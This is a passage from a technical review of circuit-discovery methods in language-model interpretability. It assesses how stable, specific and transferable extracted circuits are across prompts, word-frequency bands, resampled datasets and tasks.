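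Sun argues that a model that had learned addition properly would treat a + b and b + a alike. Gemma's circuits for the two orders belonged to different families, and in some cases its accuracy differed by more than 20% between the orders. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family but fell steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different families, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one. Sun reports further links between stability and generalisation for Boolean expressions and questions about sports, and finds that asking a model to reason step by step can make its circuits more stable.

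The addition results show a correlation. An unstable circuit may cause errors, or failing on long numbers may itself change the model's ablation scores. Correct addition also doesn't require a single circuit. A model that reads from left to right receives the digits of a + b and b + a in a different order, and could handle both correctly with different heads. Rank correlation is a further weakness because it gives the order of unimportant edges as much weight as the order of important ones, and this graph has over 79,000 edges. The correlations also need comparing with those between repeated extractions for one subtask.

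### Token positions and dataset schemas

Sun's soft circuits give each edge one score for the whole prompt, as most automated methods do. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show how this can distort a circuit even when all prompts have the same length. With invented scores for three edges at two token positions:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
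|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Edge A has the largest effects but ranks last because they cancel when summed. Edge C ranks first, although it is never the most important edge at either position. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, Haklay and colleagues found that 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed between scoring with and without cancellation, compared with 3.9% when the scoring stayed the same and only the data sample changed. Using each edge's largest effect instead of the sum changed 17.5% of the top edges, compared with 3.6% between samples.

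Prompts of different lengths make this worse. An edge with a small effect at every position gets a higher total on a longer prompt, so a few long prompts can add it to the circuit even though it does little at any single position. Keeping the positions separate doesn't solve the problem, because the fifth token may be part of a name in one prompt and a comma in another. Averaging the scores at position five then mixes two different steps of the computation.

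Haklay and colleagues use position-aware edge attribution patching, which gives each component a separate node at every position and also scores the edges through which a head carries information from one position to another. On the "greater-than" task, the resulting circuits had far fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at all positions or none.

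For prompts that don't line up, they use a dataset schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might be the subject, and in another prompt "Black Plague" would fill the same span with more tokens. The score of an edge e between two spans is

g(e) = (1/|D|) · Σ Σ g(x, e′)

where the outer sum runs over the prompts x in the dataset D, and the inner sum over all token-level edges e′ that connect those two spans in x. In tests with two models and three tasks, these circuits needed fewer edges than ordinary ones for the same faithfulness. Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people.

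Scores can still cancel within a long span. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, which is a problem for the two IOI families. If the labels follow the names' roles, the recipient comes first in ABBA prompts and second in BABA prompts, so one schema can't cover both. If the labels follow the order of the names, the same span contains the recipient in one family and the giver in the other. The researcher therefore has to decide which prompts share a structure before extracting the circuit. For Python, the parser could supply the spans, but `import os` and `from os import path` would still need separate schemas.

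### One circuit seen through noise, or several?

Circuits extracted from single import statements may differ for two main reasons. The model may have one import circuit that the tracing method recovers imperfectly, missing different parts on different prompts. Averaging is then the right remedy, because random errors tend to cancel. Or the model may have several circuits, and averaging merges them into one that no import statement uses in full. The share of each prompt's circuit that recurs across the task isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because recurrence would be incomplete in either case.

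Checking which components appear together helps distinguish random extraction errors from distinct circuits. Suppose two heads each appear in half of the extracted circuits. If the method misses each head independently at random, they will appear together in about a quarter of the circuits. If both belong to the same one of two distinct circuits, they will appear together in about half, and if they belong to different ones, they will almost never appear together. But errors may not be independent, since long prompts might push several components below the cut-off at once and create a family of circuits that reflects only prompt length.

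A high faithfulness score doesn't rule out a merged circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks on purpose, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges:

| Circuit extracted from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
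|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who had only the mixed data could have reported the mixed circuit as a faithful circuit for a single task.

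Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before extracting circuits. They score every edge on each prompt, keep the edges that account for 99% of the total score, and cluster the prompts by these patterns. As a control, they divide the same prompts at random and extract a circuit from each random group. When they mixed prompts from IOI and a sequence-copying task in GPT-2 small, the clustering formed seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The random groups mixed the tasks, and their circuits worked on both. Since two tasks produced seven groups, the number of clusters isn't a count of mechanisms.

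The results within a single task were weaker. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as IOI sentences with two or three people, and tested each variant's circuit on the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For those 7 pairs, clustering largely separated the two variants, although the researchers had set the number of clusters in advance. The clusters' circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed a division in two. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. Clustering can therefore suggest where a task might divide, but researchers need to test each group's circuit on the other group's prompts to find out whether the division affects what the circuits do.

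## Changing the dataset while the task stays the same

Cross-condition transfer measures how well a circuit extracted from one set of prompts works on another. It is the most direct test for a dataset artefact. Suppose two sets of prompts pose the same task but yield different circuits. Each circuit should work best on its own prompts if the model handles the two sets differently, but about equally well on both sets if the prompts only influenced which edges the method selected.

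### A copying task with common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this test with a task in which the meaning of the text cannot interfere. Each prompt is 21 unrelated words: a five-word prefix, a target word, ten distractors, and the same prefix again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated prefix with random words, which removes any reason to predict the target.

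The rule is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers could change how common the words were without changing the task. They counted words in The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and formed four frequency bands, each spanning a factor of about 3.5. Because rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, they used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths, which left 703 words per band. A control condition drew on all four bands, with common words appearing more often, as they do in ordinary text.

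For each of these five conditions, they generated three datasets of 1,500 prompts each. They ran ACDC on every dataset with five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. They set ACDC's threshold on the control condition and kept it fixed for the others, so tuning could not create differences between bands. The four larger models predicted the target at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70M did so only 30% of the time in the lowest band and 67% in the highest, which makes its circuits harder to interpret.

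### How different the circuits looked

Two circuits from the same band come from separate datasets, so their overlap shows how much the extraction varies by itself. The average Jaccard overlaps were:

| Model | Same band | Different bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
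| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The frequency band affects which edges ACDC selects, since the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in every model, but the effect is small compared with the variation between repeated extractions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands overlap by about 0.37, while two circuits extracted from the same band would be expected to overlap by only 0.39. Someone who extracted just one circuit per band wouldn't have the second figure, and might conclude from the first that the model copies common and rare words in different ways.

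Two further observations seemed to support specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were larger. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the circuit for the lowest frequency band contained 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the highest. Circuits for rare words also transferred better. In the same model, circuits from the two lower bands reached 92.1% accuracy on prompts from the two higher bands, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. The model might need extra parts for rare words, or the larger circuits might contain more of the edges that help with any copying.

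### What the band-specific edges do

To find out, Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions' circuits contained them. Edges in all five form a strict core, and edges in only one are band-specific. They added each band's specific edges to the strict core and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The transfer efficiency is

(average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own condition)

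It is 1 if the edges help every condition equally and 0 if they help only their own.

| Model | Gain on own condition | Gain on the others | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

The same number of random edges added at most 0.03. So the band-specific edges help with copying in general. Their labels are also unreliable, because only 1% to 2% of these edges recurred in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the strict core. EAP-IG selected quite different edges, but its circuits gave a similar result. Their advantage on their own band was at most 4.6 percentage points and was sometimes negative.

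A small own-band advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remains in the ACDC results and is statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. The three largest models give this argument little support, because zero ablation shrinks the gains themselves to 0.004 or less, which leaves no room for an advantage to appear. The edges still help only in Pythia-160M, where they add 0.127 on their own band and on the others alike. Under mean ablation, the advantage is not statistically significant in any model, but in the three largest it is between 0.05 and 0.07, larger than under resample ablation. The strict core also stops working in those models under mean ablation, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Real specialisation of a few points therefore remains possible.

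### The core that most circuits share

The strict core alone recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. In the four larger models, a looser core of edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The strict core's low recovery in Pythia-1.4B therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models share little across bands.

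Noisy extraction explains how both results can hold. Suppose an edge belongs to the copying mechanism and each extraction has an 80% chance of finding it. The edge will appear in all five circuits only 33% of the time, but in at least three of them 94% of the time. So requiring an edge to appear in all five can discard most of a mechanism that every condition uses.

The strict core contains the induction mechanism. In Pythia-1B, it includes every head the researchers labelled as an induction head. Heads that attend mostly to the beginning-of-text marker are rarer in the core than elsewhere.

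ACDC's one-by-one pruning probably accounts for the rest of the variation. If two routes do the same job, removing either has little effect, but once one is gone, ACDC has to keep the other. A slight difference between datasets can decide which one it keeps. Consistent with this, when the researchers ranked the edges by EAP-IG score, most band-specific edges fell beyond the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while core edges ranked well inside it. They call the resulting pattern phantom specialisation. They leave open whether the model has several independent routes or one mechanism that can be pruned in several ways. Settling this would require ablating several of the circuits together.

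Comparing models of different sizes can create another false pattern. When all five models are pooled, a circuit's size has a correlation of 0.96 with the share of its edges in the strict core, but within a single model the average correlation is 0.01.

### Exchanging internal states between bands

The researchers also replaced the residual-stream vector at the final position of one prompt with the vector from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then output the other prompt's target. At the layer where this worked best, the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. When both prompts came from the same band, the rate differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

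This result shows that the model stores the finished answer in the same form for common and rare words, but it gives little evidence of how the model computed it. Bayat Makou and colleagues take the result as causal evidence that the bands' internal representations are interchangeable. However, the best layer for the swap was the last one in three of the five models and close to the end in the other two. By then, the vector at the final position largely determines the output, so swapping it would transfer the answer even if the model had computed the two answers in entirely separate ways. The transfer tests are better evidence for a common mechanism.

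Predictions form in later layers for rare words than for common ones. When the researchers decoded the residual stream after each layer as if it were the final one, the prediction stabilised 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% of the way for common ones. They found no explanation for the delay, which appears in both the full model and the extracted circuits.

### Keeping edges or keeping nodes

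All the accuracies so far come from edge-level evaluation, which leaves only the selected edges intact. Many studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected outgoing edge. To see how much this can matter, suppose information from the prompt can reach the output through head P or head Q, and the extracted circuit has only two edges, input → P and Q → output.

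| Edge | Selected? | Edge-level evaluation | Source-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| input → P | yes | intact | intact |
| input → Q | no | corrupted | intact |
| P → output | no | corrupted | corrupted |
| Q → output | yes | intact | intact |

In edge-level evaluation, P receives the clean prompt but cannot pass anything on, while Q passes on only what it computed from the corrupted prompt. The circuit fails, as it should, because it contains no path from input to output. In source-level evaluation, selecting the edge input → P also restores input → Q. This completes a path through Q, so the same two edges can produce the right answer.

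In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core's accuracy is 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M the difference is 22 points. ACDC kept only about 3% of the edges in the larger model, so source-level evaluation restores many unselected edges and makes the strict core look nearly complete, although most of the edges it needs are missing. Source-level evaluation also can't distinguish circuits that keep different edges from the same nodes, and a comparison between datasets has to assess those differences.

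### Could the tests have found real specialisation?

Finding no functional difference means little if the tests could not have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicates which rule to use. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and answer with the token that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the query in a fixed table memorised during training. Two prompts that differ only in the first token can therefore have different correct answers.

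Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in three of the four layers broke the copying rule but not the memorised rule, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before extracting any circuit that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The same procedure then detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (average transfer efficiency −0.06). On prompts for the other rule, a circuit produced the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers.

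These two rules are easy to separate because one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder. For the frequency bands, the tests detected own-band advantages as small as 0.016, so they would have detected a large band-specific contribution but might have missed a very small one.

They also repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, extracting another 75 circuits. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Only three bands had enough nouns of matching length for the main analysis. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. The own-band advantage was at most 0.019 and was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. The edges found in at least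 three of the five conditions again recovered almost all of the accuracy.

However, circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models. Rare-word circuits in the copying task therefore seem to transfer better because they are larger. If task A's circuit works on task B's prompts but B's circuit fails on A's, researchers should compare the circuits' sizes before concluding that task A includes task B.

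### Good averages and bad prompts

Average accuracy can also hide the opposite problem, a circuit that does well on most of a dataset and fails badly on particular prompts. An early search for such failures, by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, examined the published circuits for the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks. For each task they sampled a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. With clean and corrupted prompts paired as in the original datasets, the results were:

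| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

If the full model is almost certain of a name, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that name a probability of roughly 0.00015. The prompts behind the large values look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob". The greater-than circuit has no comparable failures. In its worst case, for an event that began in 1520, the model predicts "30" as the final year and the circuit predicts "21", and both are valid.

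The main experiment paired clean and corrupted prompts freely, so the place and the object could change along with the names. The IOI circuit's mean divergence rose to 5.15 and its maximum to 14.64. This test goes beyond what the circuit's discoverers had claimed, since it also corrupts information about the place and the object. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the task doesn't require this information and that the published explanation of the circuit doesn't include it.

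Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the other four involve a basketball. In all ten, the correct answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so components outside the circuit might instead carry information about gender and push the output away from the correct name. Varying the objects and the genders independently would distinguish between the two explanations.

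Finding rare failures requires estimating a high percentile of the divergence rather than its mean, which takes enough prompts to sample the tail. With 1,049 independent prompts, for example, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This guarantee applies only to prompts from the same source. The IOI dataset has eight possible objects, so sampling more prompts from it can't show how the circuit handles any other object.

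High average transfer between frequency bands could also hide failures of this kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same individual prompts. In the four larger models, the pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Circuits from different bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band, so the band doesn't explain why some circuits fail on prompts where others succeed.

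### Circuits from resampled data

Generating several datasets is easy for an artificial copying task and harder for natural text. The bootstrap estimates, without new prompts, how much a circuit depends on its particular sample. It draws a dataset of the same size from the existing one with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 such datasets for each task and model, extracted a circuit from each with EAP-IG, and compared the circuits. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

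| Model | Task | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-than | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The low overlaps on greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B and on IOI in GPT-2 small are the most informative, because those circuits usually agree with the model. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 66% or 80% of prompts hasn't captured the behaviour, so its instability is weak evidence about circuits that have.

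Averaged over models and tasks, the overlap was 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.79 between freshly generated datasets and 0.80 between paraphrased ones. This is odd, since the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing fresh data. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error also fell from 0.66 under the bootstrap to 0.15 with fresh data. So the setups probably differed in something besides the resampling, such as the size of the datasets or of the circuits.

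Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched each edge of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces the error in both estimates. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is small enough to keep a strong edge near the top of the ranking. Edges near the cut-off can still swap ranks with nearby edges, as they seem to do in ACDC.

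The method's settings also affect which circuit is found. The researchers extracted 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying the data, the scoring method, the type of ablation and the pruning. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, but just 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and only a handful in more than 80%. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, changing two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts. This is consistent with different circuits performing the same function, but similar error rates don't show that the circuits fail on the same prompts.

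Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This measures whether an extraction can be repeated, not whether the circuit is correct or specific. The copying circuits from Pythia would fall below this threshold, although a circuit from one dataset worked almost perfectly on another from the same band. Li and Subramani's circuits for different tasks in Gemma 2 2B, which consist mostly of the same MLP blocks, would exceed it.

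Researchers can also use the bootstrap to choose the edges. They score every edge on each resampled dataset and keep only those whose effect is consistent. With invented scores from five resamples:

| Edge | Scores | Average | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.26, 0.33, 0.28, 0.31 | 0.30 | yes |
| B | 0.90, −0.20, 0.80, 0.70, −0.10 | 0.42 | no |

Ranking by the average would put B first, but B's score depends on a few prompts that some resamples leave out. The method in Arad and colleagues' comparison that dropped edges with inconsistent signs follows the same principle. For the Pythia circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues instead took a majority vote over circuits from separate datasets, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. They recommend at least three extractions, and five or more for models with over a billion parameters. This requires considerable compute, since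 extracting their 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

Like random controls, the bootstrap can't expose a keyword artefact, because every resampled dataset contains the same keyword. It can also keep an edge that only half the prompts use, because the edge's average barely changes between samples.

### Frequency bands and prompt families

The Pythia results seem to conflict with those of Franco and colleagues, who found that the IOI circuits of individual prompts in GPT-2 small form two families according to the order of the names. Both may be right, because replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change where the model has to look for the answer, but reversing the order of the names does. Rai and colleagues' comparison of task variants also suggests that structural changes to a prompt affect function more often than changes in word frequency. In most of their pairs, though,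 only one of the two circuits failed to transfer, and a difference in circuit size could have caused some of those failures. As Bayat Makou and colleagues note, Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuits of one family work on the other family's prompts.

The transfer test would help to decide whether the model uses different mechanisms for the ABBA and BABA families. A researcher would extract circuits from several separate datasets from each family, with the same method and threshold, and identify the edges that recur in only one family. If the specialisation is phantom, adding the ABBA edges to the shared core should help both kinds of prompt about equally. If the mechanisms differ, adding those edges should help mainly ABBA prompts, as in the task with two rules.

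The test would need position-specific edges because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together. A circuit from one family could therefore succeed on the other by using an edge at a position where the first family never used it. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own results, where the fixed layout of the prompts limits its effect. In IOI, the names swap positions between the families, so the test could falsely indicate a shared mechanism.

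Even position-specific edges might miss the difference, because Franco and colleagues found that the same name mover head works in both families but receives different signals. A more decisive experiment would be to remove from the name mover's input the direction that marks the repeated name in BABA prompts, leave the rest of the full model intact, and measure how much performance drops on both kinds of prompt. The researcher would then repeat this with the ABBA signals, using the removal of a random direction of the same strength as a control. If each removal mainly harms performance on its own family, the model solves the two kinds of prompt differently. If both removals harm both families equally, the families differ in their traces but not in their mechanism. If neither removal does any harm, backup heads may be compensating, and the researcher would have to remove the signals from their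 inputs too.

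## Circuits shared between tasks

A circuit can recur across wordings, word frequencies and fresh datasets just because every task needs its components. Only a comparison with other tasks can reveal this. The first such comparisons found a large overlap between the circuits for particular pairs of tasks, which researchers took as a sign that the model reuses one algorithm. Later work found heavy overlap even between tasks with no obvious algorithm in common.

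### Names and coloured objects

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the IOI task with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt mentions, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. The researchers chose this task because, although its sentences look nothing like IOI sentences, both tasks require the model to choose one of several items in the text and copy it.

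They traced both circuits with path patching, which changes one component's output and lets only chosen later parts of the model respond to the change. They first found the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, then worked backwards to the heads that most affected those, and so on.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads detect that a name occurs twice | Heads detect that an object occurs twice |
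| 2 | Three inhibition heads mark the repeated name as one to ignore | Three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about |
| 3 | Mover heads copy the other name, and a negative mover head makes the repeated one less likely | Mover heads copy the colour |

The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

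Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for two more tasks to see whether any two tasks would overlap this much. Of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, three also appear in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shares four of its 16 components with both, and all four are mover heads. These overlaps are 17% to 25% of the newly traced circuits. Measured the same way, as a share of one circuit, the IOI circuit contains 25 of the 28 heads in the Colored Objects circuit, or 89%. The 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects also can't come from MLP blocks that every task needs, because that comparison covered only attention heads.

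GPT-2 Medium always answers these prompts with one of the three colours but is right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colour words. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the intervention relied on knowing which colours were wrong. The negative mover lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, and correcting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Correcting only the inhibition heads is more informative. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads responded as the IOI circuit predicts, attending less to the wrong colours and contributing roughly three times as much to the right answer. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works in the same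 way on very different text. This is the best causal evidence for a common mechanism, but it concerns a step that the two circuits don't share. Without the intervention, the model gets no benefit from this connection on Colored Objects, and replacing the inhibition heads' activations with those from another prompt even improved its performance slightly.

The overlap also shrinks in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer, the two tasks share five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the ten IOI heads act as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both. A larger model may carry out the same step with different heads, so a low overlap doesn't rule out a shared algorithm.

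### Ten ways to edit a string

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) chose tasks with known relationships. They trained a 58-million-parameter model to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. For example, "copy" outputs the string unchanged, "repeat" outputs it twice, "echo" doubles the last symbol, "reverse" outputs the string backwards, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. For each operation, they learned a mask over individual units that kept the circuit small and faithful, then tested the circuit on the other operations.

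| Circuits A and B | Jaccard overlap | Accuracy of A on B's task | Accuracy of B on A's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, copy | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |
| echo, copy | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| swap, reverse | 0.42 | 27% | 1% |
| swap, shift | 0.38 | 7% | 0% |
| reverse, shift | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |

Among these circuits, the share of units in common poorly predicts whether one circuit can perform another's task. The repeat circuit copies almost perfectly, although it contains only 42% of the copy circuit's units. The reverse circuit contains 57% of them, more than any other circuit, but never copies a string correctly. These figures suggest that the repeat circuit does much of its copying with units outside the copy circuit, although Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others.

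The ablation may partly explain the failure to transfer. When the researchers tested a circuit on another task, they kept the units outside it at their average values from the circuit's own task. A reverse circuit therefore ran with the rest of the model held in a state typical of reversing, which could push the model towards reversing regardless of what the prompt asked for.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a circuit transfers between two tasks because their answers are similar. On the swap task, the copy circuit's outputs had a similarity of 0.64 to the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. But swapping changes only the ends of a string, and at the positions where the correct outputs of copy and swap differ, the similarity was 0.01.

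The researchers also combined the repeat and reverse circuits. The repeat circuit alone performs "echo" correctly on 6% of strings and the reverse circuit on none, but the combined circuit does so on 78%. They take this as a sign of modularity, meaning that parts can be recombined for new functions. The combined circuit is larger than either one alone, so the natural control would be the repeat circuit plus enough random units to match the combined circuit's size.

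### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani argue that such studies can't tell whether a shared component reflects a shared algorithm or is needed for every task. This is too harsh on Merullo and colleagues, who did compare unrelated tasks, though only in a few small comparisons. Li and Subramani examined six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each task, they extracted a circuit C(i) from each of 1,000 prompts. Each circuit usually contained the top 10% of units, which were either components or single MLP neurons.

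The consensus circuit S(P) contains every unit that appears in at least a share P of the n single-prompt circuits. Consistency is then the average share of a prompt's circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

Reuse@P = (1/n) · Σ |S(P) ∩ C(i)| / |C(i)|

Suppose four prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, E} and {A, C, F}. At P = 50%, the consensus circuit is {A, B, C}. It covers all of the first circuit and two-thirds of each of the others, so Reuse@50% is 75%. At P = 100%, only A remains, so Reuse@100% is 33%.

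For necessity, they compare the consensus circuit with a capacity-conserved control, a random set drawn from the rest of the model with the same number of units of each type:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the model scores 90% intact, 20% with the circuit ablated and 65% with the control ablated, the necessity is (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.90 = 0.5.

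Specificity requires the other tasks. Let Δ(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A when the researcher ablates task B's circuit. The specificity gap of task A is

Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

Suppose addition loses 70 points without its own circuit, and 68, 71, 66, 72 and 68 points without each of the other five in turn. The average loss for the other five is 69 points, so the gap is 1 point. All six circuits would be highly necessary for addition.

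That is close to what they found for components. The results for circuits from the top 10% of units, with P at 50%, were:

| Units and method | Median Reuse@50% | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

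Component circuits recur across prompts but aren't specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific but recur very little. Li and Subramani found the same contrast when they replaced activations with their means instead of zero. Under EAP-IG, the gaps were 1.6 points for component circuits and 36.1 points for neuron circuits.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The component-level necessity scores are the least reliable, because a matched control often can't exist. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 42 attention heads and all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves no MLP blocks for a control drawn from outside the circuit. Relevance patching selects far fewer MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, so matched controls are possible, and necessity is 0.11 compared with 0.47 under EAP-IG. Some of the EAP-IG score probably reflects the general damage of losing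 MLP blocks, although relevance patching may simply select less important components. The specificity gap largely avoids this problem because it compares circuits with one another, and component circuits from the same model and method have similar sizes and often a similar mix of component types.

Neuron circuits differ greatly in size, which affects their specificity gaps. In Gemma 2 2B, the colour-question circuit contains about 6,900 neurons and the other tasks' circuits about 1,200 on average, so ablating the colour-question circuit should do more damage whatever it contains. The hard science questions provide better evidence. Their circuit has only 173 neurons, about a fifteenth of the average for the other tasks, but ablating it still does much more damage to those questions than ablating the other tasks' circuits does.

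Neuron circuits have low consistency, but some neurons recur far more often than chance would predict. A single-prompt circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24,000 neurons, and a consensus circuit keeps about 2,200 of them on average. If each circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. Removing these recurring neurons, 1% of the model's total, is enough to cause large, mostly task-specific losses. IOI is an exception, since its accuracy doesn't change without its consensus neurons.

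High consistency across a task's prompts doesn't show that a model can do the task. Li and Subramani followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Component circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens, long before the model could add or answer the multiple-choice questions better than chance.

Which circuits seem specific also depends partly on the extraction method and the model. We might expect the method to matter, because changing it altered these circuits more than changing the task did. Under relevance patching, component circuits have specificity gaps of about 13 points in both Gemma models and about zero in the other three.

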